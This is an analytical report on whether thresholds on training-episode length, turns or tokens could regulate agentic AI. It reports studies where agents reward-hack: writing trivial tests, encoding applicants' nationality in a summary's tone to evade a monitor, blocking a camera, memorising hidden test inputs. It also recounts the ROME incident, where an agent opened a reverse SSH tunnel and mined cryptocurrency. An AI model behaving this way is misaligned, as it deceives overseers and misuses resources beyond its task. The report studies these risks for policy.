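The agent can still learn to work towards a distant result, but only by steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on a hidden set of proper tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests.

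In the second environment, the agent decided on loan applications. It rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and described an English teacher with identical finances as needing "careful consideration". The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

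The third environment varied the horizon over a wider range. An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. If the agent blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes in and earn 2 points. This scored higher than pushing in one box if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. It became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew.

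Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less perceptive overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task, though at some horizons it still performed well without cheating, even when the errors were large. So a horizon limit that is safe with one overseer could leave an agent unable to do the task with a less perceptive one.

These results support the idea behind a horizon limit, but not a limit on turns. Both language-model environments had only two steps per episode, so a cap of 20 turns, or even three, would have permitted all the cheating. Cutting the link between the second step's reward and the first step's training prevented it.

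A one-step horizon was not always enough, either. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the agent's first step with the score obtained when a frozen model finished the episode. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. The optimisation horizon was still one step, but the reward now depended on what happened later. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. And a model may cheat over several steps because of tendencies it acquired elsewhere, even if this stage of training gives it no incentive to.

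An agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less total reward than one trained to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder, so an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, but think it may become necessary when people can no longer tell whether an agent's strategy is good.

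The experiments are small and were designed to include a hack that increased reward. In the programming task, the model was told to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiments show that a longer optimisation horizon can cause cheating that a shorter one avoids, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### What the 2026 studies measured

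No published study from 2026 appears to vary only the training horizon of a language agent and measure reward hacking or resistance to correction. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists reward hacking over several turns as future work and suggests it may be more pronounced over longer horizons because a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions.

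*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares reward hacking in single-turn and multi-turn training. A model learned to hold conversations, and a second model scored each of its replies. In both kinds of training, performance on a separate test rose and then fell while the scores kept rising. The model also used some of the same tricks in both, such as asking several questions in one reply. Adding turns didn't prevent the hacking or obviously change it. This is weak evidence about long horizons, because the reward for a conversation was the average score of its replies, and a model could raise that average one reply at a time.

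The length of a task at the time of use has a clearer relation to cheating. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The measure of hacking was the difference:

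gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines, and the largest was 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a supposed compiler, 2,900 lines long, that had memorised the test inputs.

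The gap also includes honest failures. An agent that tries to build a working database but can't get its parts to fit together will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, just like an agent that cheats. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if many of the gaps were failures of skill. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. They varied the length of the task but not the training, so their results support Osogami's limits on agents in use better than they support limits on training episodes.

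### What longer training does to ability

Studies of ability are easier to find. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares two versions of a web-search agent that differed only in how much text an episode could hold during training. The agent produced a valid answer in 99.88% of attempts with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but in 66.97% with a limit of 64,000, because many searches reached the limit before the agent could finish. These unfinished searches also weakened the training signal.

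*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports on agents that learned to use a computer's command line by copying a stronger model. Agents trained on the shortest horizon gave up too early. Those trained on a horizon three times as long persisted productively, and those trained on the longest, four times the shortest, persisted too much. The excess persistence mainly wasted time and computation. A regulator might still worry about an agent that won't stop, but the paper measures reliability and efficiency.

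The danger depends partly on which abilities training improves. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training. They sampled 16 actions from each version in the same situation and scored them. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn coding task, they scored each piece of code by the tests it passed. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, they could calculate the value of every move exactly.

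| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose the better action, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained model finished the task from an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Untrained model finished the task from the same error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

In an average situation, the trained model was slightly less likely to make the better choice, but it was much better at recovering after the researchers inserted a mistake and did better late in a task.

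That advantage depended on having enough turns. With all 70 turns available in FrozenLake, the trained model solved 72.4% of tasks at least once in eight tries, compared with 61.6% for the untrained one. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7% and the untrained model 30.3%. This lends some support to Osogami's idea of capping actions in use, since a tight cap removed the benefit of long training. But the researchers could undo much of that effect with a method they call BudgetMix, which gives each training task a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns. The resulting model solved 37.6% of FrozenLake tasks with a quarter of the turns and 73.5% with all of them.

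In FrozenLake, the average cap was 38.5 turns under BudgetMix and 70 in ordinary training, but the BudgetMix agent was at least as good at every length tested. A regulator who assumed that a lower average cap meant a weaker agent would have ranked the two wrongly.

Zhu and colleagues see a practical danger in an agent that relies on recovering from its mistakes, because some mistakes, such as a wrong payment or a deleted database, are permanent. A less certain worry is that an agent which has learned to get past obstacles might treat a permission check or a human refusal as one more obstacle. Their experiments do not test this, since the errors in them were ordinary wrong moves.

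### The ROME incident

The best-documented case of dangerous behaviour during agentic training involves the coding model ROME. *Let It Flow* reports that a cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but then found that the alert times matched episodes in its training records in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

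In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside the company's cloud. Such a tunnel lets the outside computer send commands back, and because the connection starts from the inside, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of the prompts asked for tunnels or mining, and the tasks didn't require them.

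The team attributes the behaviour to autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning, and calls it an "instrumental side effect". That would fit the theory that agents gather resources because resources are useful for many goals. But the team doesn't show that mining or tunnelling raised the agent's score. It also doesn't compare these episodes with shorter ones, or the trained agent with the same model before reinforcement learning. The model could have been reproducing scripts from its earlier training data.

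The incident supports monitoring tool access more than limiting episode length, because an agent can open a tunnel with a single command. Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would have been more effective than a length limit. The team responded by adding training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of how to handle them safely.

### Long tasks from short training

A threshold on episode length assumes that agents need long episodes to learn long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple reason to doubt this. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The longest task that it completes with probability s then has about this many steps:

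H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. A developer could in principle make that improvement using only one-step training episodes, and the model would then handle tasks ten times as long without having been trained on any of them.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models they tested, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

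Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the transcript, later answers got worse, and making the models larger didn't solve this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the transcript. The software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the transcript, which may have helped.

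They also tested how many steps a model could carry out in one message with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, managed no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Those are 2025 models. Each of these tasks would count as a single turn, regardless of the number of steps. Whether skill at long reasoning carries over to acting with tools is a separate question.

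The experiment gave the model the plan, so it is little evidence of whether a model trained on short tasks could decide what to do over a long one. *h1* (2025) studies a curriculum that begins with short chains of steps and lengthens them. Its mathematical model separates reliability on an isolated step from reliability at a given depth in a chain. It makes a less favourable assumption about short training, namely that training on shorter chains does not improve reliability at that depth.

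Suppose a model gets an isolated step right 99% of the time, but after the tenth step it also loses track 10% of the time at each step. Its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.99²⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 29%. Perfect accuracy on isolated steps would raise this only to 35%. Under these conditions a limit on training length would have a real effect, because the model would lose track only in episodes longer than ten steps.

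Agents probably need some practice on long tasks, but less than one might think. The study of command-line agents suggests this, since its best results came from training on all the short examples and then on only half of the long ones. This produced a more reliable agent than training on the full long set. The training was by imitation, so a rule about reinforcement-learning episodes wouldn't have applied to it.

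### Short-sighted learners that act for the future

A developer might also train with a horizon of one step and get an agent that acts for the future by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Here the agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

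| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point on the next move. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, and agents trained with a basic algorithm did so.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a method that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Selection favoured cooperators because an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per move, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. This happened even though each agent's training counted only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely. A different algorithm, Q-learning, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs with γ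 = 0 and no selection. This was because an agent that was cooperating had usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it wrongly associated cooperation with higher rewards.

Cooperating with oneself is harmless, but the same mechanism had a more worrying effect in a simulated news recommender that predicted which articles users would click. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further.

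Krueger and colleagues largely fixed the problem in the game by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier moves, but this didn't work for the recommender. These systems are tiny, and the agent in the game had only one adjustable number. But developers of large models also try several versions and keep the ones that perform best. If they judge performance over weeks of use, they are selecting for results over weeks. An inspector who read only the training settings would miss this selection.

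### How often would a threshold be wrong?

Nobody can yet calculate error rates for a horizon threshold, because the known cases aren't a representative sample. Researchers built several of them to produce bad behaviour. We can still judge which errors would be common.

The rule would restrict a lot of harmless training. A limit of 20 turns would restrict training on the 70-turn grid game, Liang and colleagues' simulated chores and Zeng and colleagues' customer-service tasks. A limit of 200 would allow all of these but still restrict training on ordinary software projects such as those used to train Qwen 3.8.

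Even a fairly accurate threshold would flag mostly harmless runs if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 training runs would produce a dangerous agent, and that a threshold flagged 8 of those 10 along with 30% of the rest. It would flag 305 runs, of which 297 were harmless. A regulator might accept that if flagged runs were only inspected more closely, but banning them would stop about 37 harmless runs for each dangerous one.

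The number of false negatives depends on which danger the threshold is meant to catch. A turn limit would miss much of the cheating, since agents learned to cheat in two-step episodes. Training on long episodes seems a more relevant warning sign that an agent will secretly pursue a plan for months, because such a plan takes abilities that long episodes help to develop. But a developer could build some of those abilities by training a model to take short steps accurately, training it to imitate long examples, or selecting among finished models, and the threshold would miss all three. No experiment has come close to testing for a months-long plan, so the evidence for a horizon threshold is weakest for the danger that could do the most harm.

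## Would a length threshold wrongly catch long reasoning without tools?

A length threshold would wrongly catch this kind of reasoning if it counted tokens. A model learning to solve maths problems may write tens of thousands of tokens in one answer, call no tools, and get a score only at the end. This is a long episode with a long reward delay when measured in tokens, but it lasts only one turn, and the reward arrives in that turn. A rule meant to permit AI tools and restrict agents should presumably permit this training, because the model only takes in a question and gives back an answer.

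### One long answer against thirty searches

The run in *DeepSeek-R1* ended with a cap of 65,536 tokens per answer, and some later runs have used caps of about that size or larger. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, and rewarded only its final answers and their layout. The cap began at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 training steps until it reached 64,000. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller model from Zyphra, trained on maths, puzzles and code with a cap of 81,920 tokens for most of the run. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) used a lower cap of 16,000 tokens, chosen so that fewer than 10% of attempts exceeded it at the start.

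The last row of the table is the search agent VSearcher, for comparison.

| Model | Token cap | Turns | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (2025) | 32,768, then 65,536 | 1 | 0 |
| Small maths and code models (2026) | About 16,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero (2026) | About 4,000, rising to 64,000 | 1 | 0 |
| ZAYA1-8B (2026) | About 65,000, then 81,920 | 1 | 0 |
| VSearcher (2026) | 30,000 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |

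A threshold of 40,000 tokens would catch three of the four reasoning runs and miss the search agent, which is the opposite of what it should do. The caps are high, but the actual outputs are also long. In ZAYA1-8B's first stage of reinforcement learning, half the answers were longer than about 17,600 tokens, and in a later puzzle stage the reasoning ran to about 50,000.

Measuring episodes by clock time would restore the expected order, with tool use taking longer than reasoning without tools. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 50,000-token answer takes about 17 minutes, while VSearcher could take two and a half hours on a question. But a faster computer would shorten either episode without changing what the model learned.

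A regulator could also set the token threshold higher. A threshold of 100,000 tokens would exempt every reasoning run in the table and still catch the 700,000-token software projects used to train Qwen 3.8. But it would miss VSearcher and most of the other small agents whose developers have published their limits. The regulator would also have to raise it whenever reasoning caps rose. Some search agents run longer than VSearcher. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the cases in one test of search exceeded the 128,000 tokens that the model could hold.

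An inspector outside the company may not know the cap. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports that developers typically don't publish the number of tokens they allowed in training, so researchers have to estimate it from the length at which a model's answers tend to stop. The amount of text a model can accept is a poor guide to the cap. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for example, accepts 262,144 tokens but almost never writes more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

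Evidence is mixed on how much a token limit would hold back reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when its developers removed a constraint on length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, from Yandex, reports that performance fell substantially when the model was trained only on maths solutions shorter than 8,000 tokens. But Tang and colleagues found that raising a smaller model's cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made its answers much longer and its reward only slightly higher. They later retrained their large model on its own shortest correct answers, with the redundant parts removed, and its score on the 2026 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. So a developer could sometimes meet a token limit by making a model more concise, which might even improve it.

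### Counting turns

The simplest fix is to count turns. This gets the main comparison right, since Ring-2.5-1T-Zero's 64,000-token answer counts as one turn and a full VSearcher episode as about 30.

A length threshold counted in turns would wrongly catch some training on Sudoku. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a small model on puzzles with 40 blank cells. The model filled in one cell per turn and then saw the updated grid, so solving a puzzle took at least 40 turns. A limit of 20 turns would restrict this training. The same limit would allow training on the same puzzles if the developer asked for the whole grid in one answer, because each puzzle would then take one turn.

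Counting turns can also miss agents, because a model that writes programs can make dozens of tool calls in one turn. And a turn count can catch reasoning without tools if a developer trains the model to think in fixed chunks and the regulator counts each chunk as a turn.

### Counting only actions with outside effects

Another fix is to count only actions that affect something outside the model, as Osogami proposes for agents in use. A long proof would then count as zero, and a tool call that only does a calculation would too, on a strict reading. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes a model that practised Countdown, a number puzzle, and made about one tool call per attempt by the end of training. Few people would want to restrict that run as training for an autonomous agent.

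But the strict reading also gives VSearcher a count of zero, because none of the three tools Zhang and colleagues gave it (text search, image search and web page reading) is meant to change anything. An agent that follows leads across the web for two hours would get the same count as a model that does algebra for two hours. Osogami avoids this by counting calls to other software whether or not they change anything, but that method also counts the Countdown calculation.

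The rule is also hard to apply to training, because developers often train agents on copies and simulations, where the customers, orders and refunds are invented. A literal reading would exempt a model that learned to shop in a simulated store, because it never placed a real order. A drafter could fix this by counting changes to the simulated store as outside effects. But the Sudoku grid is also a simulated environment that the model changes, so the Sudoku run would again count as 40 actions.

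### Requiring both length and tool use

A regulator could restrict only episodes that are long and use tools. This would exempt ZAYA1-8B's 50,000-token puzzle answers, which involve no tools, and the Countdown run, which uses a tool only about once.

The result depends on how the rule measures length. If long means more than 40,000 tokens, the rule again misses VSearcher. If it means more than 20 tool calls, the tool-use condition is redundant, because any such episode has already used tools. The rule also needs a minimum number of calls. Otherwise, a 60,000-token proof would be restricted if the model checked one sum with a calculator. In *Learning to Use Tools*, the average number of calls per attempt rose from below one to about one during training, so a rule triggered by a single call would have applied to a growing share of attempts in the same run.

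Even with a sensible minimum, the rule would catch some models that show little sign of becoming general agents. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to solve maths problems with a coding tool. After training, it did well on science questions but was no better at general tool use than before. The rule would still restrict it if its attempts were long enough and used the tool often enough.

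### Exempting mathematics

The last fix is to keep the numbers unchanged and exempt named subjects, such as mathematics or formal proofs. This would correctly exempt R1-Zero's maths training, however long its episodes are.

It would also exempt *AgentMath* (2025), whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to call a tool, how to use it, and how to correct its own code after a failure. These are general agent skills, even though the subject is mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that tool use learned in one subject transferred well to a range of other reasoning tasks. rStar2-Agent's flat result on general tool use is evidence against such transfer. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns reasoning tasks and relied on a standard tool interface designed to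 encourage transfer. Still, a developer who wanted to train an agent under a maths exemption would have a method to start from.

Mixed runs are a more ordinary problem. In the first phase of ZAYA1-8B's main training stage, about 46% of the tasks were maths and 54% were code. A regulator would have to decide whether the exemption covered the whole run, none of it, or only the maths.

Counting turns misclassifies the fewest of these cases, and most of its errors come from how a developer divides up the work. But all four fixes assume that long reasoning without tools should be exempt.

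### The case against an exemption

Long answers seem to involve planning. Tang and colleagues' model began to divide its answers into numbered steps, check its work and explore several approaches in parallel, without being rewarded for doing so. They interpret the step markers as "localized forward planning", meaning that the model sets the purpose of the next stretch of text before writing it. The Yandex team counted how often maths solutions backtracked, checked a result or set a subgoal, and found that the counts rose closely with length. When a worked solution was too long for an early stage of training, Zyphra's developers kept the answer and cut the end of the reasoning, because the beginning tends to contain more of the planning.

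This evidence is about what a model writes, and a model can write "Step 2" without having planned anything. Any plans also extend only as far as the answer, and working out which lemma to prove first doesn't require planning what to do next month. But breaking a goal into parts, noticing a dead end and backtracking are skills that an agent needs too.

A limit on training also doesn't stop someone from later putting a reasoning model in an agent program. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws based on the scale of pretraining may miss abilities that come from reasoning. A rule about episodes that exempted all reasoning would miss them too.

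*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this worry. They built about 14,000 exercises in which a model reads a document of up to 64,000 tokens and writes one answer of up to 16,000 tokens, without calling any tools. In some exercises, the model must find a fact stated in different words from the question, and in others it must draw a conclusion from several pages. About 18% are maths problems that another model had rewritten as stories, with the numbers scattered through an unrelated text.

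They used these exercises to train AgentCPM-Explore, a small model that its developers had already trained as an agent. They then tested it on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, and on the web-research test BrowseComp, giving it three tries at each question.

| Extra training on reading tasks | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 27.0% |
| 25 steps | 67.7% | 29.0% |
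| 50 steps | 70.9% | 34.0% |

The gains were 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 on BrowseComp. Every exercise was a single turn with no outside actions, so each of the first three repairs would have exempted the run. An exemption for maths would have covered about a fifth of it. The gains are plausible because a web agent must read a lot and the exercises trained reading. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it covers one model and two tests. More importantly, the model could already act as an agent, so the experiment does not show that training on reading or reasoning can turn a model into one.

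The Yandex report includes a larger gain that is harder to interpret. The developers saved versions of their model before and after a reasoning stage, then gave both the same introductory agent training. The later version repaired 54.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software, compared with 31.0% for the earlier one. But the reasoning stage used training on written examples, not reinforcement learning, and the report's abstract says it covered agent interaction as well as reasoning. Some of the 23-point gain may therefore have come from examples of agents at work.

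### What reasoning training doesn't practise

The reply is that a model writing a proof never has to deal with anything except its own text. Cheng and colleagues express the difference formally in their paper on the Agent-R1 software. In single-answer training, each action is a token, and its result is certain:

next state = current text + the token just written

In agentic training, the environment may respond in ways the model can't predict. A web page may have moved, or a customer may have changed their mind. A model reasoning without tools can make and correct many mistakes in a 60,000-token answer, but it never has to recover from a failed command.

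Yuan and colleagues' experiment is a better test of the reply than Xu and colleagues' because it started with a model that was not already an agent. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is small and had received no reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues trained one version on maths alone, and two others on maths plus Sudoku, Minesweeper and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They rewarded one of these two for the result of each game and the other for each move. They then tested every version on simulated household chores and online shopping, which none had been trained on. The shopping score gives partial credit for an imperfect purchase.

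| Training | Chores completed | Shopping score | Shopping tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Maths | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Maths and games, reward for results | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Maths and games, reward for moves | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

Maths training carried over to acting, which counts against the strongest version of the reply. After the training, the model completed about nine times as many chores, but it still failed almost nine in ten chores and was no better at completing a purchase.

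Part of this gain may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required form rather than from learning to plan. Before training, the model scored 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-choice science test where blind guessing would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After maths training, it scored 35%. Learning to finish answers properly would help with almost any test, including the chores.

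Training directly on the tasks helps far more. The related model Qwen3-4B completed about 75% of the chores after Cheng and colleagues trained it on them. In a separate run, training on the shopping tasks raised the share it fully completed from 23.8% to 44.2%. The comparison is rough, because Yuan and colleagues used a less developed base version and the two teams ran their tests separately.

ZAYA1-8B is much better at mathematical reasoning than at multi-turn agent tasks. Zyphra gave it no reinforcement learning on those tasks and expected it to lag on them. Over all of its reinforcement learning, its score on a hard maths competition rose from 39.2% to 71.6%, while its score on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, rose by about 3 points, to 36.3%. A rival model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored lower on the maths, at 63.6%, but 82.1% on τ²-bench. ZAYA1-8B's 3-point gain may not have come from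 training on reasoning, because the final stage covered chat and following instructions.

On this evidence, the reply holds up fairly well for a model that has only practised reasoning. That practice improves acting a little, but much less than direct practice does. But these models are all small by current standards, and a larger one might transfer more. The reply is weaker for a model that has also had agent training, because it can already act, and better reading or reasoning helps it act better. Xu and colleagues' result is an example of this.

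The effect of an exemption therefore depends on whether it applies to a training run or to a finished model. A run-by-run exemption would cover the maths expert that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, even though the expert's skill ended up in a model that also acts as an agent. An exemption limited to models with no agent training at any stage would close that gap, but it would cover very few models. Even ZAYA1-8B might not qualify, because Zyphra included some examples of agents using tools in an earlier stage of the model's training.

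## What happens to the numbers when a long task is trained in short segments?

Training on a long agent task can leave a record of short episodes if the developer splits the task into segments, which are parts that it stores, scores or trains on separately. Long reasoning can have the opposite effect and make a run with no agent in it look long. Developers already segment tasks for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory or keeping expensive processors busy.

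Splitting a long task into short segments reduces the lengths recorded in the log, but only some ways of splitting it also shorten the optimisation horizon. For most methods, this depends on whether the reward for a segment is affected by what happens in later segments, either directly or through a learned prediction. If it is, training can still favour an early action for its distant results.

### Long attempts in short contexts

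A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. In *ECHO*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a context of 32,000 tokens. When the context filled up, the software started a new one containing the question, the latest turns and the model's notes on some earlier turns. The software allowed up to five restarts, so one attempt could use up to 192,000 tokens, which it stored in several pieces.

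In simplified form, an attempt trained this way contributes the following to the update:

signal = Σⱼ Σₜ A × log π(aₜ | cⱼ,ₜ)

Here j is the segment index, t is the turn index, and π(a | c) is the probability that the model takes action a after reading context c. The advantage A has no j because every segment gets the same advantage, calculated from the final answer. Xie and colleagues therefore call the segment index "only bookkeeping". The opening search gets credit for an answer given several contexts later, as it would in one long transcript.

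By the end of training, ECHO's attempts averaged 45.3 turns in 3.13 stored pieces, or about 14 turns per piece. SUPO, which condenses older text into a running summary, averaged 62.5 turns in 4.18 pieces, or about 15 per piece. An inspector who counted each piece as an episode would see almost no difference in episode length, although SUPO's attempts were 38% longer. Working across several contexts also produced better agents, with ECHO answering 43.4% of the test questions, compared with 28.9% for GRPO in a single context.

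ECHO changes only how the formula assigns credit. If an attempt beats its group's average, the algorithm credits the last segment, the earlier turns whose notes the model chose for its last context, and the writing and choosing of those notes. Other turns, and all turns in attempts that do worse than average, get nothing. Credit can therefore go to turn 60 and turn 4 but skip most of the turns between, so a single figure for the credit-assignment horizon can't describe it. The reward for turn 4 still depends on the final answer.

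Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, did something similar for reasoning without tools. Their model wrote in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software erased the context and gave the model the question, the first hundred tokens of its answer and the last 4,000 tokens it had written. Each later chunk therefore added 4,000 new tokens, and five chunks made an answer of up to 24,000:

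8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000

A second run allowed 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens. If a regulator measured length by the context, both runs would fall far below a threshold of 40,000 tokens, even though the second allowed longer answers than R1-Zero's training did.

The model got one reward, for a correct final answer, and every chunk shared the resulting advantage, so the model was learning to end each chunk with text that would help in the next. The version trained on answers of up to 24,000 tokens did at least as well as one trained with a single context of that size. It also solved some competition problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens, so the training limit didn't cap the length of its answers in use.

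Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with this method on answers averaging 94,000 tokens would take one H100 processor 7 months, compared with 27 months using ordinary long contexts. *InftyThink+*, a 2026 paper on a related method, describes the change as separating reasoning depth from context length. The savings in computing would give even a developer with no interest in regulation good reason to adopt the method.

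### Every step as its own training sample

In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer in attempts of up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent saw recent screenshots and a one-line summary of every earlier step, then clicked, typed or called a tool. The training software turned each step into a separate sample, so a file of these samples would look like thousands of one-turn tasks.

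The score came from the end of the whole attempt: +1 for success or −1 for failure, less small penalties for length. The software turned it into a GRPO advantage and divided that evenly among the steps. In some runs it also added a bonus for using tools:

credit for a step = advantage ÷ T + 0.1 × bonus

The advantage is divided by the number of steps, so with an advantage of 1 and no bonus, each step gets 0.02 in a 50-step attempt and 0.1 in a 10-step attempt. Splitting the attempt into samples does not shorten the reward horizon, because the first step's credit still depends on the last step's result.

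By contrast, a step earned the bonus for a tool call that ran without an error, did more than read information and didn't repeat an earlier call, and nothing that happened later could change it. Within 23 training steps, the agent's use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks did not improve. Many of its calls ran but achieved nothing. For example, none of 23 calls to one find-and-replace tool did what the task needed.

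That is roughly what you'd expect from a reward with a one-step horizon, which is given for making a call whether or not it helps. It isn't clean evidence, though, because the agent was also trained on the final result, and training on the final result alone didn't improve accuracy on unfamiliar tasks either. A regulator reading the file would need to separate the two parts of the credit, because one has a horizon of up to 50 steps and the other a horizon of one.

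### Attempts that continue in the next training round

A few very long attempts in a training round can delay the update and leave other processors idle. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution called the partial rollout. The software saves an unfinished attempt, and the updated model continues it in the next round. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this method with making training practical at a context of 128,000 tokens.

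If each round allows 32,000 new tokens, an answer of 128,000 tokens would take four rounds, and a slightly different version of the model would write each quarter. A log of any one round would show at most 32,000 tokens, but the grader scores only the complete answer.

The practice is still in use. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) trains a model for scientific work and pauses unfinished attempts once enough others have finished to fill a batch. *Iris* (2026) does the same with a search agent, whose only reward depends on whether a judge model accepts its final answer. Because older versions of the agent wrote the earlier parts of a resumed attempt, the algorithm gives more weight, up to a limit, to text that the current version is more likely to write than the older one was.

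Pausing an attempt does not change the optimisation horizon if the algorithm trains on the whole attempt. However, Kimi Team and colleagues also allow for leaving some earlier segments out of the update. If a developer trained only on the last segment, it would no longer use the final score to train the model on the opening of a paused attempt, and the horizon would shrink for those attempts. A declaration that mentioned only "partial rollouts" would not show which of these the developer did.

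A fixed cap on answer length does limit the horizon. The survey describes DeepScaleR, a training recipe for maths that capped answers at 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then 24,000. An answer that reached the cap ended there, so no later text could affect its score. The horizon was therefore at most 8,000 tokens in the first stage, although this limit had tripled by the last.

### Scores that predict the ending

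A developer can also score each step as soon as the model takes it. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes a scoring model for agents that estimates the average final result after a given action in a given situation. If similar repairs succeed 30% of the time when the agent edits the code at once and 50% when it reads the error log first, the scoring model would give those actions 0.3 and 0.5. Training on these scores alone would reduce the reward delay to zero, and each episode could last one step. But reading the log scores higher only because of what usually happens afterwards. Value estimates used in shaping and bootstrapping also bring later results into an early reward, so the test treats them as predictions too.

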